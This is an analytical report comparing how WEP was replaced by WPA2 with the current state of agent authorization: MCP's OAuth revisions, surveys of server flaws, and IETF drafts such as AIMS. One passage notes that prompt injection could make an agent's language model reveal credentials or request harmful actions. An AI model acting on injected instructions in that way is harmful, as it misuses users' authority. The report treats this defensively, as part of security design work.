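WEP used a cipher called RC4, which turns a key into a long stream of random-looking bits. The sender combines this stream with the data in each packet. The stream must never repeat, because an eavesdropper with two packets encrypted by the same stream can cancel it out and often work out what both contain. To vary the stream, WEP added a 24-bit number to the shared key for each packet and sent that number unencrypted. There are only about 16.8 million such numbers, and Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner calculated in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001) that a busy access point (the base station of a Wi-Fi network) would use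 them all in less than half a day. The standard fixed the length of the number, so no compliant product could avoid the problem. Later in 2001, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that some of these numbers also leaked information about the key, which let an attacker recover it within hours.

Longer WEP keys gave little protection. By 2007, a faster attack could recover a 104-bit key in about a minute. *Attacks on the WEP protocol* (Tews, 2007), written by one of the attack's developers, also describes a break-in reported that year. The attackers entered a company's network and stole the records of about 45 million customers, including card data.

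### Certification and new hardware

The Wi-Fi Alliance, an association of manufacturers formed in 1999, tests whether wireless products work together and lets those that pass carry its "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED" label. It had no legal power to ban WEP, but it could change the requirements for the label.

It began with WPA (Wi-Fi Protected Access), a temporary replacement based on part of an unfinished standard. WPA still used RC4, so older equipment could run it after a software update, but it changed the key for each packet. Wi-Fi Alliance (2003) announced the first certified products that April, and WPA became mandatory for certification in September.

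WPA2 followed in September 2004. It used AES, a much stronger cipher that some older equipment could not run. It was optional at first. Nearly 600 products had passed the test by 13 March 2006, when Wi-Fi Alliance's *WPA2 Security Now Mandatory for Wi-Fi CERTIFIED Products* (2006) announced that every newly certified product would need WPA2.

People disagreed about how much power the label had. An analyst quoted in InternetNews' *Cracks in the Armor* doubted that the Alliance could make manufacturers recertify their products. But in eWEEK's *Wi-Fi Alliance to Promote WLAN Security*, the technology chief of a legal aid organization said he used the label to screen out products without WPA. If enough buyers do this, manufacturers that ignore the rules lose sales, and certification can work without legal force.

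The Alliance required the stronger protocols long before it banned the weak one. In 2006, new routers had to support WPA2 but could still offer WEP for older laptops. The Alliance later planned to forbid WEP on newly certified access points from January 2013 and on all newly certified devices a year later, according to CWNP's *So Long Insecurity*, which criticized the schedule as too weak. Even on that schedule, the ban would have come about 12 years after researchers broke WEP.

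An organization that ran its own network could act sooner. Eduroam, the Wi-Fi service that universities share, stopped allowing WEP in May 2009, according to Jisc, which supports digital services in British education.

### How long WEP lasted

Certification applied only to new products, so WEP survived on equipment that people already owned. Several surveys show how long. *Wi-Fi Deployment in Dublin*, by Malone, Murphy and Duffy, covers the same suburb in 2002 and 2022. *Factual and Legal Risks regarding wireless Computer Networks* reports a 2002 survey of Bonn and Cologne, and Tews cites a German student's estimate from 2006. A researcher cycled around San Diego with a scanner for Sophos (2014), and ISPreview (2016) gives results from the security company Kaspersky. Kampourakis, Smiliotopoulos and colleagues searched a public database for industrial networks in *In Numeris Veritas* (2025).

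| Survey | Networks | WEP | No encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin suburb, 2002 | 21 | 14% | 86% |
| Bonn and Cologne, 2002 | 283 | 28% | More than 50% |
| Area in Germany, 2006 | Not given | About 61% | 22% |
| San Diego, 2014 | 8,048 | 3% | 18% |
| Worldwide hotspots, 2016 | 31 million | 2.7% | 22% |
| Same Dublin suburb, 2022 | 13,570 | 0.2% | 4% |
| Industrial sites, seen since 2020 | 1,087 | 6.3% | 2.0% |

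The places and methods differ too much to give an exact trend. Securelist, Kaspersky's own site, puts the share of WEP at about 3.1% instead of 2.7%. But WEP was probably more common in 2006 than in 2002, even though the attacks were public. Many owners who had used no encryption seem to have turned on WEP, which worked with all their devices. In 2007, some manufacturers were still selling devices that could not use anything better.

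In San Diego, 79% of the networks used WPA or WPA2 by 2014. The planned ban had barely begun by then and did not affect existing equipment, so most of the decline probably came from people buying new routers, which had to support WPA2 from 2006. Internet providers that supplied routers with the stronger protocol already turned on may also have helped.

WEP was still much more common on the industrial networks than in the Dublin suburb, perhaps because factories and power stations replace equipment less often than households. Kampourakis and colleagues found these networks by searching for names such as "Siemens" and "PLC", so their sample may not be typical. Only 1.9% of the networks used WPA3, which the Alliance has required on new certified devices since July 2020.

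### Comparing the two cases with agent permissions

| | Encrypted email | Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|
| Who could compel adoption | An employer, for its own staff | The Wi-Fi Alliance, for new certified products, and operators, for their own networks |
| Whether one side could upgrade alone | No, because the recipient needed a key | Partly, because an owner could replace the router but also needed compatible devices |
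| How visible failure was | Very little, because unencrypted mail arrived normally | Researchers published attacks and newspapers covered them, but victims rarely noticed eavesdropping |
| When the stronger option reached majority use | Not by December 2026 | Between about 2006 and 2014 |

The owner of a Wi-Fi network could usually make it more secure by replacing or updating everything on it, while someone who wanted encrypted email also needed their correspondents to adopt it. In both cases, people noticed the drawbacks of stronger security before the benefits, because a recipient could not open a message or an old laptop could not connect.

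The delegation layer of agent permissions is more like encrypted email, because it also depends on the receiving side, and companies may choose different token formats. A vendor that supplies both the agents and the services they use could solve the problem for its own customers, as WhatsApp did, without settling which open standard others adopt. This is a reason both to lower the probability of a common delegation standard and to expect it later.

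But an agent's software can attach and check tokens automatically, while email users often had to manage keys themselves. The 3.36% figure would be a poor guide to a system that handled tokens by default. Companies may also agree on a format because they want their agents to work across organizations. If large vendors accepted each other's delegation tokens without special setup, that would suggest the comparison with email is too pessimistic.

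The connection layer has more in common with Wi-Fi. A tool's operator can require a login on its own server if its customers' software supports it. A directory of tools or a large customer could require support for a standard login, much as the Wi-Fi Alliance required WPA2. If adoption followed the Wi-Fi pattern, new products would support the safer option within a few years, but the weak one would remain in use for another decade or more.

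Those intervals may not carry over to software. A company can update a hosted tool overnight but may never replace a server it has forgotten. WEP also had a flaw that affected every compliant product, which gave the industry a clear reason to abandon it. Some tool servers can reasonably do without a login, so a certifier would have more trouble writing a general ban on servers that lack one.

A label for agent tools could have the same gap as the 2006 Wi-Fi label if it required OAuth but still allowed permanent API keys. Such a label would not bring the third threshold any closer.

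## Permission rules in the Model Context Protocol and how servers apply them

The Model Context Protocol is the closest thing to a common standard for agent tools, so it provides the best current evidence about the connection layer. In 20 months, its maintainers went from no login rules to a detailed OAuth procedure. Server operators apply those rules unevenly, and surveys differ on how many follow them.

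### Five revisions in 20 months

Like many technical standards, the MCP specification gives three words fixed meanings. Developers who follow it have to do anything marked "MUST", can skip anything marked "SHOULD" if they have a good reason, and can choose whether to do anything marked "MAY".

| Revision | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | First release, with no required authentication |
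| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for web connections, with a recommendation that clients register themselves automatically |
| June 2025 | Each token works at one server only |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents become the preferred way for a client to identify itself |
| July 2026 | Dynamic Client Registration, the older way, becomes deprecated, and clients have to check who issued an approval |

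The first revision of MCP didn't need login rules because developers mainly used it on their own computers. The AI application started the server as a local program that strangers could not reach. MCP's OAuth rules still don't cover these local servers, which take keys and passwords from the computer's settings.

A server on the open internet needs its own protection. Zhou and colleagues describe how the March 2025 revision made OAuth 2.1, together with PKCE, the framework for web logins, but this only determined how a login should work if a server had one. The November 2025 and July 2026 texts of the Model Context Protocol both make authorization as a whole "OPTIONAL". Even a web server that checks credentials only "SHOULD" follow the OAuth rules, so an operator can keep using fixed API keys without breaking a "MUST".

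The June 2025 change dealt with stolen or misused tokens. Suppose the user in the Tokyo booking approves a token for the flight-search server. If the payment server accepted the same token, a dishonest flight-search operator could use it to charge her card. Clients must now name the server they want a token for, and each server must refuse tokens issued for any other. Goland's defence of bearer tokens relied on this limit, among others.

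A token for the right server can still carry too many permissions. MCP has no common list of scopes, so each server defines its own. The server can tell a client which scopes a request needs. If it doesn't, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list, which the maintainers intend to be short. When a task later needs more, the server refuses the request and lists the missing scopes, and the client asks for a new token that covers those and everything it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing a permission partway through a task, but its tokens tend to carry more permissions as the task goes on.

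### Connecting to an unfamiliar server

Under the July 2026 rules, a first connection to a protected server works like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document about itself.
2. The client reads this document to find the authorization server that handles logins.
3. The client obtains or presents a client ID, which identifies the program that is asking for access.
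4. The user approves access in her browser, as in the photo-printing example, and the client sends the resulting token with every request.

The first three steps are needed because an MCP client often has no previous relationship with the server. The printing service's developer could register with the photo site by hand, but this becomes impractical with many clients and servers. Orlando (2026) mentions 110 MCP clients in *Archestra now supports Okta's Cross-App Access*, and Anthropic lists more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Connecting each of those clients to each server would take more than 104,000 manual registrations.

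### Two ways to register a client

Dynamic Client Registration automates how a client registers with an authorization server. The client sends the server its name and the address where the user's browser should go after she approves. The server immediately issues a client ID, without anyone reviewing the request.

The server therefore has only the unverified information that the program supplies about itself. If registration is open to everyone, an impostor can register under a familiar app's name, and the user may see that name on a genuine approval page. The authorization server must also keep a record of every client that registers.

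With a Client ID Metadata Document, the developer publishes a short file on the web, and the file's address serves as the client ID:

1. The client gives this address to the authorization server.
2. The server downloads the file and checks that the address inside it matches.
3. The server reads the client's name and permitted return addresses from the file.
4. It refuses to send an approval code to any return address that is not in the file.

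An impostor can copy an app's name but cannot put a file on the app maker's domain. The same file also works with every authorization server that supports the method, so the app doesn't have to register with each one separately. Auth0, which sells login software, calls the method a simpler and safer default.

An impostor can still publish a file on another domain and give the client a familiar name, so the approval page needs to show the domain, or the server needs to check it against a list of domains it trusts. Checking the list is optional. The domain also gives less protection to an app on the user's computer, because another program there may be able to pose as the app and receive the approval code.

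The method is not yet a finished formal standard. Parecki and Smith (2026) published another Internet-Draft of it in July, but that month's MCP revision cites an earlier draft.

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets an order for clients that support all the registration methods. They should first use any existing registration with the server, then try a metadata document, then fall back on Dynamic Client Registration, and finally ask the user to enter the client's details. Falling back on Dynamic Client Registration lets new clients work with old servers.

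### Checking who issued an approval

A client that uses many authorization servers could send an approval code to the wrong one, and a malicious server might be able to use a code meant for another server. The July 2026 revision therefore has the client record which authorization server it will use before it opens the browser. When the reply arrives, the client compares that record with the issuer named in the reply and stops if they differ. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* also prohibits clients from reusing one authorization server's credentials with another.

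Authorization servers "SHOULD" include their name in the reply, but they are not required to. If the name is missing, the client must reject the reply when the server has announced that it includes one; otherwise, the client continues without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision. Until then, the check protects only users whose authorization servers have adopted it.

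Tabata counts six changes to authorization in the July revision and finds no fundamentally new idea among them. The changes apply established OAuth practice to agents, which should make them cheaper for companies to adopt because existing login systems may already support some of them.

### Approval by an employer

Under ordinary MCP authorization, each employee must approve each server. A company with 1,000 employees and 20 servers would need 20,000 approvals, and some employees might connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

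Enterprise-managed authorization moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service that handles its staff logins. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced the stable version on 18 June 2026. It works in four steps:

1. An administrator decides which groups of employees may use which MCP servers.
2. An employee logs in to the AI application through the identity provider.
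3. The application obtains a signed statement about her identity from the provider.
4. The application exchanges this statement for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server, and she never sees a separate approval page.

The administrator can see and change everyone's access in one place. As with post-quantum encryption, a few organizations can make the change for many users. However, one setting that is too broad can give thousands of employees' agents more access than they need. The administrator also approves only access to a server, so that approval doesn't determine whether a particular payment or deletion should go ahead.

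Okta was the only identity provider that supported the extension at launch, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code also supported it, along with seven servers, including those of Asana, Figma and Linear. Atlassian, another of the seven, described its support as a private beta. WorkOS lists Datadog, Notion and Slack as later additions on Claude. Ten servers are about 1% of the number in Claude's directory, but all ten belong to widely used work products, so they may handle a much larger share of companies' tool calls.

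### The move to a foundation

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a project of the Linux Foundation. Netscape similarly let the IETF take over SSL. Rivals are more willing to build on a protocol that no competitor owns.

MCP's maintainers still work much faster than an IETF committee. They published five revisions in less time than the average IETF standard in Simcoe's study took to finish. They may also move into the delegation layer, since *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) makes agent identity a priority for the next stage.

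Rapid changes to the specification cause problems for people who run servers. The maintainers recommended Dynamic Client Registration in March 2025, made it optional eight months later and deprecated it eight months after that. A developer who followed the original advice could have had an outdated server within 16 months. Zhou and colleagues partly blame the mismatch between a fast-changing specification and hurried deployments for the flaws they found. In their view, many developers built just enough of the login procedure to make a connection work.

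### What the surveys measured

Researchers have tried to measure server security in several ways. The security company Astrix had a language model read the documentation of open-source MCP projects, and Skverer reports the results in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*. For *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to servers listed in two public directories. *Exposed by Design*, Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, and Zhou and colleagues all searched for live servers, but with different tools.

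| Source | What it counted | Date | Used OAuth | Open without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | 5,205 open-source projects | 2025 | 8.5% | Not measured |
| Sohail | 76 servers that accepted a connection | June 2025 | Not given for the whole sample | 9% |
| Censys | 12,520 live services | April 2026 | Not given | Not given |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | Published May 2026 | 30.45% | 40.55% |
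| *Exposed by Design* | 414 audited servers | July 2026 | 8.2% | 23% in one larger scan |

The OAuth column doesn't show a trend, because the studies measured different things.

Astrix looked at the credentials that a server uses to reach another service, such as GitHub. The 8.5% figure doesn't show how many servers require OAuth from their own users, because a server could do so and still use an API key to fetch data from elsewhere. The study also relied on written instructions instead of running the servers, and the language model could not identify the type of credential for 26.4% of them. Many of the projects run on a user's own computer, where MCP's OAuth rules don't apply.

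*Exposed by Design* left out servers that rejected its first message. A correctly configured OAuth server may do this, since it should reject a client without a token. The audit therefore excluded many of the servers most likely to use OAuth, so its figure of 91.8% without OAuth is probably too high for live servers as a whole.

Servers without OAuth aren't necessarily open, because they may require an API key. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of the 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials, a far smaller share than the 91.8% of audited servers that lacked OAuth.

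In the larger study, Zhou and colleagues found candidate servers through two search engines that index machines on the internet. They acknowledge that this method may miss servers behind content delivery networks, which relay traffic for many websites. In Sohail's small sample, 65 of the 76 servers used the network of Cloudflare, which provides such a service. If managed platforms often sit behind these networks and usually require a login, the larger study would overstate the share of open servers.

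### Copies, decoys and disappearing servers

Even with a perfect scan, researchers would have to decide what counts as one server. Censys found 319 nearly identical services named "Civic Agent Network", each for a different area. A simple count gives their operator 319 times the weight of a company with one server. Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates by internet address, but when they examined 1,118 OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as redundant. Their total of 7,973 probably includes many more copies, so it is closer to a count of addresses than of independent operators.

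Some of the most alarming-looking services may be fake. Censys found one that offered production settings and apparent API keys, but thought it was probably a decoy or a test.

Servers also come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* found that 193 of the 464 servers it had confirmed on 21 July were missing three days later. Many were probably experiments. A one-day survey can therefore include hundreds of servers that nobody will use again.

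Censys counted 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Because it had started scanning only on 24 April, much of the increase probably came from its scanner finding servers that already existed.

Censys did not break its results down by type of authentication. Its scanner could read tool names on 11,379 services, more than three times the number of open servers that Zhou and colleagues found. Some of these services may list their tools for anyone but require a key to run them, so a readable list doesn't prove that a stranger could use the tools.

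Censys also reported that 89.4% of services used the March 2025 revision and fewer than 2% used either of the next two. These figures may overstate how many operators had fallen a year behind, because in those revisions a server normally answers with the version the client requests if it supports that version. Censys treated March 2025 as the current revision, so its scanner may have requested it, and newer servers that supported it would then have replied with the older number.

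None of these surveys weights servers by usage or potential harm. Censys classified only nine services as payment processors, so the overall percentage would hardly change if all nine switched to OAuth.

### The effect of hosting defaults

Sohail's study is too small to estimate how common logins are across MCP, but it usefully compares hosts. Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, places its own OAuth login in front of them. Of the 56 Smithery servers Sohail tested, 53 required a login and connections to the other three failed. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, ten required a login, seven were open, and connections to three failed.

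Sohail acknowledges that developers who choose Smithery may care more about security than others. But with Smithery's setup, they also don't have to add a login themselves.

*Exposed by Design* reports that the easiest way to build an MCP web server leaves it without authentication, and that popular hosting platforms will put it online without adding any. It compares this with the databases Redis and Elasticsearch, which also accepted unauthenticated connections by default until widespread exposure forced a clean-up. It proposes that MCP developer kits turn OAuth on by default, so that a developer would have to choose to leave a server open.

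This could work quickly for new servers because a developer kit reaches far more projects than any campaign to persuade individual operators. It would do less for servers already deployed, and a developer who only wants a quick test may switch the login off.

Better protection would also make later surveys harder. Sohail could not inspect the tools on 63 of the 76 servers because those servers required a login. As more servers require logins, outside researchers will see a smaller and less typical part of MCP unless operators give them access.

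### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

In the 119 OAuth servers that they tested in depth, Zhou and colleagues confirmed 325 flaws.

| Flaw | Servers affected | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration accepted any return address | 114 | 95.8% |
| Server allowed logins with missing or weakened PKCE | 81 | 68.1% |
| Approval page did not show the return address | 72 | 60.5% |
| Server did not properly check the return address | 28 | 23.5% |
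| Server mishandled a login passed on to another service | 18 | 15.1% |
| Server accepted a client ID that nobody had registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| Server let a client use an approval code twice | 6 | 5.0% |

Of the 119 servers tested, 115 (96.6%) had a registration flaw. This is not an estimate for all OAuth servers, because the team could automate its tests only on servers that offered Dynamic Client Registration. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers it found, 1,118 (46.0%) offered it. The team reached the final 119 by removing duplicates, broken servers and those with strict company access controls.

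If the 96.6% rate applied to all 1,118, about 44% of the OAuth servers would have a registration flaw. Even 44% may be too high, since the excluded company servers were probably better protected than the rest.

The most common flaw also stems partly from the registration method, unlike an ordinary programming mistake. A server that lets unknown clients register must accept return addresses it has never seen before, unless its operator adds restrictions. The 95.8% figure therefore largely measures how many operators left registration open without restrictions. The risk is still real, and it is a reason to change the registration method as well as to correct individual servers.

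The rules already require clients to use PKCE and to check that the authorization server supports it. But 81 of the servers would accept a login without PKCE or with its weak mode. These servers remain open to someone who sends a weaker request, even if honest clients follow every rule. Old TLS servers had a similar problem when they kept supporting export ciphers that modern browsers no longer requested.

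Automated security tests often raise false alarms, but Zhou and colleagues checked their results by hand and rejected 54 of their tool's 379 alerts as false. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, found that existing scanners classed 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts they sampled were correct. The flaws that Zhou and colleagues confirmed are much stronger evidence than those scanner results. However, Zhou and colleagues did not take over real users' accounts, so they did not measure how often criminals exploit the flaws.

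### Has authorization "mostly converged"?

*State of MCP, mid-2026 snapshot* (Chi, May 2026) describes MCP authentication as "mostly converged, mostly painful". Chi, who works for the MCP software maker Archestra, argues that well-known clients now expect remote servers to support OAuth 2.1 with PKCE.

Chi has a strong case at the publication threshold. The main vendors accept one specification, and major clients follow the same general procedure. No rival login framework for MCP has comparable support.

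The claim is much weaker if it means that most servers use OAuth. Fewer than a third of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found used it. Counting only servers that check credentials raises the share to just 51%, and this generously assumes that none of the open servers needed a login. The rest of the servers that check credentials used API keys or other static tokens.

Chi may have meant a different group. Archestra's catalogue contains about 900 servers, with official ones from companies such as GitHub and Notion near the top. If most tool calls go to official servers like these, most calls could use OAuth even though most servers don't. A count of tool calls by type of login would settle the question, but none of the surveys provides one.

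Chi's own account also contains evidence against full convergence. Companies often put a gateway between their agents and their MCP servers, and Chi says that a production gateway has to handle four kinds of credentials:

- OAuth tokens that the gateway itself issued
- tokens from the company's login system
- exchanges under enterprise-managed authorization
- old static tokens

The first three build on related standards, but the fourth remains because clients and servers don't upgrade at the same time. The gateway works as a converter, so the company has less reason to remove the old tokens.

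Chi also treated Dynamic Client Registration as a basic requirement for remote servers. Two months later, MCP's maintainers deprecated it. The industry may have converged on OAuth, but it had not settled how clients should identify themselves.

### Will the old registration method persist?

Dynamic Client Registration already has some features of a weak default. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers choose it because it is convenient and comes with ready-made OAuth software. Under the July 2026 revision, developers should not use it in new projects, but clients and authorization servers "MAY" still support it.

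Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives the earliest removal as the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, but the maintainers can wait longer. They deprecated HTTP+SSE, an older way of connecting to web servers, in March 2025, and it was still on the list 16 months later. Chi describes it as "effectively dead in new deployments", so a feature can disappear from new projects long before it leaves the specification.

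Removing registration from the text would not disable it in working software either. The IETF's bans on old versions of TLS had the same limitation. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, part of the documentation for the official Python developer kit, lists five features that the July revision retires but the kit still supports, with warnings.

Companies that sell login software have started to support the newer method, Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD). Scalekit announced support in January (*Announcing CIMD Support for MCP Clients*, 2026), and Authlete (2026) followed in February. Both handle logins for other companies, so they can bring the method to many servers at once.

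But adding the new method is easier than dropping the old one. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* sets out a plan to support both methods, with the old one as a fallback for existing clients. ExMCP, a library for the Elixir programming language, also keeps registration for authorization servers that have no usable alternative. Both choices are sensible for developers who don't want to cut off their users.

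The order of preference affects only clients that follow it. If an authorization server supports both methods, an honest client uses its metadata document, but an impostor can still use open registration. The server's users therefore remain exposed until the operator restricts or turns off registration, even if every genuine client has moved to the safer method.

Operators will find it easier to turn off open registration once the major clients support metadata documents. Makers of login software could also change the setting for all their customers in one update. This gives the industry a better chance of switching quickly than it had with WEP. Servers that run their own old login software are more likely to keep open registration for years.

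Operators may also adopt the July revision for reasons unrelated to security. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) presented it mainly as a way to make the protocol easier to run, because servers no longer have to keep track of each connection. Operators who upgrade for that reason may adopt some of the new login rules at the same time. But the authorization server is often a separate product, so updating the MCP server doesn't necessarily change how clients register.

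There appear to be no public figures on how many servers have switched since July 2026. Authorization servers list support for either method in public files, so a new scan could count both without logging in. If the scan searched for servers in the same way as Zhou and colleagues, its results could be compared with their finding that 46.0% of OAuth servers offered Dynamic Client Registration. The scan should also report how many servers support metadata documents but still accept open registration, since the safer method gives users of those servers only limited protection.

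## Formal standards for agent identity and delegation

MCP's login rules apply to one client and one server at a time. They don't establish which agent is calling, or how a second agent could prove that its authority came from a particular user. Engineers at the IETF took up both questions in 2026. They now have a shared starting document for agent identity, but no agreed way to pass authority along a chain of agents.

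### How a draft becomes an RFC

Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, so a draft's existence shows only that somebody wrote it. A successful one goes through five stages:

1. Its authors post it as an individual draft, which expires after six months unless they post a new version.
2. A working group adopts it. The group then controls the text, and the file gets a new name beginning with "draft-ietf".
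3. The group revises the draft until the chairs think it is ready, and they issue a last call for objections.
4. An area director, who oversees several working groups, reviews it. The rest of the IETF can comment, and the IESG decides whether to approve it.
5. Editors prepare the text and publish it as a numbered RFC.

Adoption means the group wants to work on the problem and accepts the draft as a starting point, though members may still disagree with much of it.

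If no existing group covers a subject, its supporters can ask for a "birds of a feather" session (BoF), where they present a charter setting out a new group's tasks. The chairs usually poll the room, but the result isn't binding, and the IESG decides whether to create the group.

### How AIMS found a working group

On 2 March 2026, four engineers from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity posted an individual draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). It describes a model called AIMS (Agent Identity Management System). An OpenAI engineer joined the group for the 30 March version, and an Okta engineer had joined by early June.

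The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* first needed a group to take it on. Slides with the same title, prepared for the IETF's March meeting, listed the options as sponsorship by an area director, an existing group or a new group. Its authors chose WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), a working group on how workloads identify themselves to one another across different systems. A workload is a running program, such as a process on a company's server.

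WIMSE discussed the draft at an online meeting on 3 June. According to the notes in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Paul Carleton, who works on MCP, said that every large company he talked to asked how to authenticate agents. Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards", because it didn't make clear when a company needed WIMSE's methods, OAuth or both.

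The WIMSE chairs worried mainly about the group's backlog, because the group had to finish its existing documents before the IESG would let it take on more. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven such documents that month, and only one had reached the write-up that precedes review by an area director.

On 20 July, at the IETF's meeting in Vienna, most speakers who discussed Kasselman and colleagues' draft supported adopting it. One opponent thought it blurred the definitions of an agent and a workload, and another participant later said that not all agents are workloads. By 9 September, the WIMSE working group had adopted the draft as draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

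Simcoe found that an average standard takes 774 days. If AIMS takes that long, counting from that September date, its final revision will come in October 2028. It might be quicker because it defines no new protocol, so companies have less to disagree about. But it relies on several unfinished documents, including the one on Client ID Metadata Documents, and the RFC editors normally hold a text until the documents it depends on are ready.

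### Treating an agent as a workload

Kasselman and colleagues argue that companies already know how to identify and control software, and that an agent is another piece of software. Under AIMS, the Tokyo booking might start like this:

1. The platform that runs the booking agent gives it a unique identifier.
2. The platform checks the agent's software and surroundings, then issues a short-lived credential linked to a cryptographic key.
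3. The user logs in and approves the agent's access, as in ordinary OAuth.
4. The agent proves its identity to the authorization server with its credential, instead of a permanent password.
5. The server issues an access token that names both the agent and the user.
6. The payment service uses both names to decide whether to allow a request, and records them.

The systems involved can alert one another to later changes, such as an account suspension or a suspected theft. A service that receives an alert must stop accepting the withdrawn access without undue delay.

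The language model never receives the credentials, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make it reveal them. This rule protects the credentials, but an attacker can still get the model to request a harmful action, which the host then carries out with a valid token.

AIMS is stricter than MCP about static API keys. Kasselman and colleagues call these keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, while an MCP server can still rely on them.

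AIMS also includes transaction tokens, which the OAuth working group is developing. A payment service may pass a request through many internal programs. If the original access token is passed along too, a thief who finds it in a log can use it for something else. The service can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token that states the amount, $847. A thief cannot change the amount to $8,470 or use the token for another payment. But these tokens are mainly for programs inside one organization, so they would not help the two agents in the Tokyo booking pass authority to each other.

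### What AIMS leaves out

Kasselman and colleagues call the user's request a "mission", here the cheapest flight to Tokyo for at most $1,500. Someone has to translate the mission into specific permissions, but the draft does not cover that step. Kasselman and colleagues also leave out a common format for permission rules, because suitable rules vary so much between companies, and they advise against standardizing one as part of this work. The run-time layer would therefore have to get its common format elsewhere.

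For the audit layer, they list what every record must contain, including the agent, the user, the action and the decision. Two companies could both follow the list and still keep logs that are hard to combine.

The draft also barely covers chains of agents. Its access token has room for one user and one agent, but the Tokyo booking involves two agents. So even if AIMS became an RFC in 2028, the earlier question about a standard for tokens that identify every agent in the chain could remain open. The individual version was also a candidate only for "informational" status. OAuth 1.0's RFC has the same status and is not a formal standard.

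A co-author of the draft defends this approach in IDPro's *Assembly Required*: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." On this view, new proposals keep reinventing token formats when OAuth and related standards already work at very large scale. The argument is convincing for one agent logging in to one service. But the OAuth working group has spent seven years trying to assemble existing advice into OAuth 2.1, which suggests that assembly can be slow too.

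Even the easier cases need some new work. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms that host many agents for each customer. The employee who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to issue credentials for the services it will use, so in practice all the company's agents share one credential. The service then can't distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

Carleton proposes that the platform sign a short statement about each agent, valid for five minutes in his example. An administrator tells the service once to trust the platform's signatures, and after that new agents need no separate registration. Carleton works at Anthropic but presents this as an exploratory draft, not the company's position, and many of its sections are still empty. He also leaves out agents that act for a user, as the agent in the Tokyo booking does.

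### The votes on new groups

On 23 July, 368 people attended a session in Vienna on a proposed working group called agentproto. Engineers from companies including Nokia, Huawei, China Mobile, Cisco and Alibaba presented the case for it. They wanted a protocol to keep track of a shared task as it passes between agents. In their example, a user planning a business trip tells an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight, and that change has to reach the right parties. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), still marked as a draft, gives the results of eight polls, including these six:

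| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

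Two of these results seem to conflict because the scope is part of the charter. If the same 210 or so people answered both questions, at least 68 of them voted for the group and against its scope. They may have wanted the IETF to start work and correct the charter later. One of the proposal's presenters warned that a "no" on whether the scope was correct should not be treated as a vote on whether it was complete.

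More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement the result. But the chairs added the question about implementation during the session, fewer people answered it, and many engineers can't commit their employers on the spot. Still, GNAP showed that the IETF can publish a careful protocol that few companies use. One participant asked why the MCP community and the developers of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, would rebuild their products on a new IETF layer when they already handled shared tasks at scale. However, someone from MCP had proposed a change to the charter, which suggests some willingness to cooperate.

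Agentproto would not settle permissions in any case. Suresh Krishnan, one of its supporters, said he expected the OAuth group to define what an agent may do and how systems communicate those rules. Stephen Farrell, who criticized its scope, thought the authorization information an agent would have to pass along was very complicated and that nobody had shown how to handle it safely. He suggested waiting for a working example and then filling the gaps.

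Two days earlier, another session had considered a proposed group, DAWN, that would help agents find services and other agents. According to the IETF (2026) minutes, speakers disagreed about whether it should cover one organization, a few partners or the whole internet. Eric Rescorla said that searching the internet and searching inside a company were totally different problems, and that searching the internet was not plausible. Others objected that the proposed charter left out trust, since an agent that searches widely will find some malicious services.

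The session ended without a decision on the charter. Éric Vyncke, the area director responsible, was unsure whether the IETF would create the group. He said the group could start in November if the discussion had settled by September, but otherwise might not be ready even by March. The IETF declined a proposed session on audit for the July meeting but held one in November.

### Counting the competing drafts

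There is no reliable count of rival proposals because the available lists include duplicates and omit important drafts. In late July, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* listed 12 related drafts, but two had the same title and covered the same idea. WIMSE's June list had seven related individual drafts but omitted AIMS, whose authors were already asking the group to adopt it.

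The competition is clearer from the agenda of WIMSE's July meeting, which had eight items from outside the group's existing work. At least four of them concerned delegated authority or human approval. One of these, PEDIGREE, addresses agents that use the credentials of the agent above them, which makes every request appear to come from the same source.

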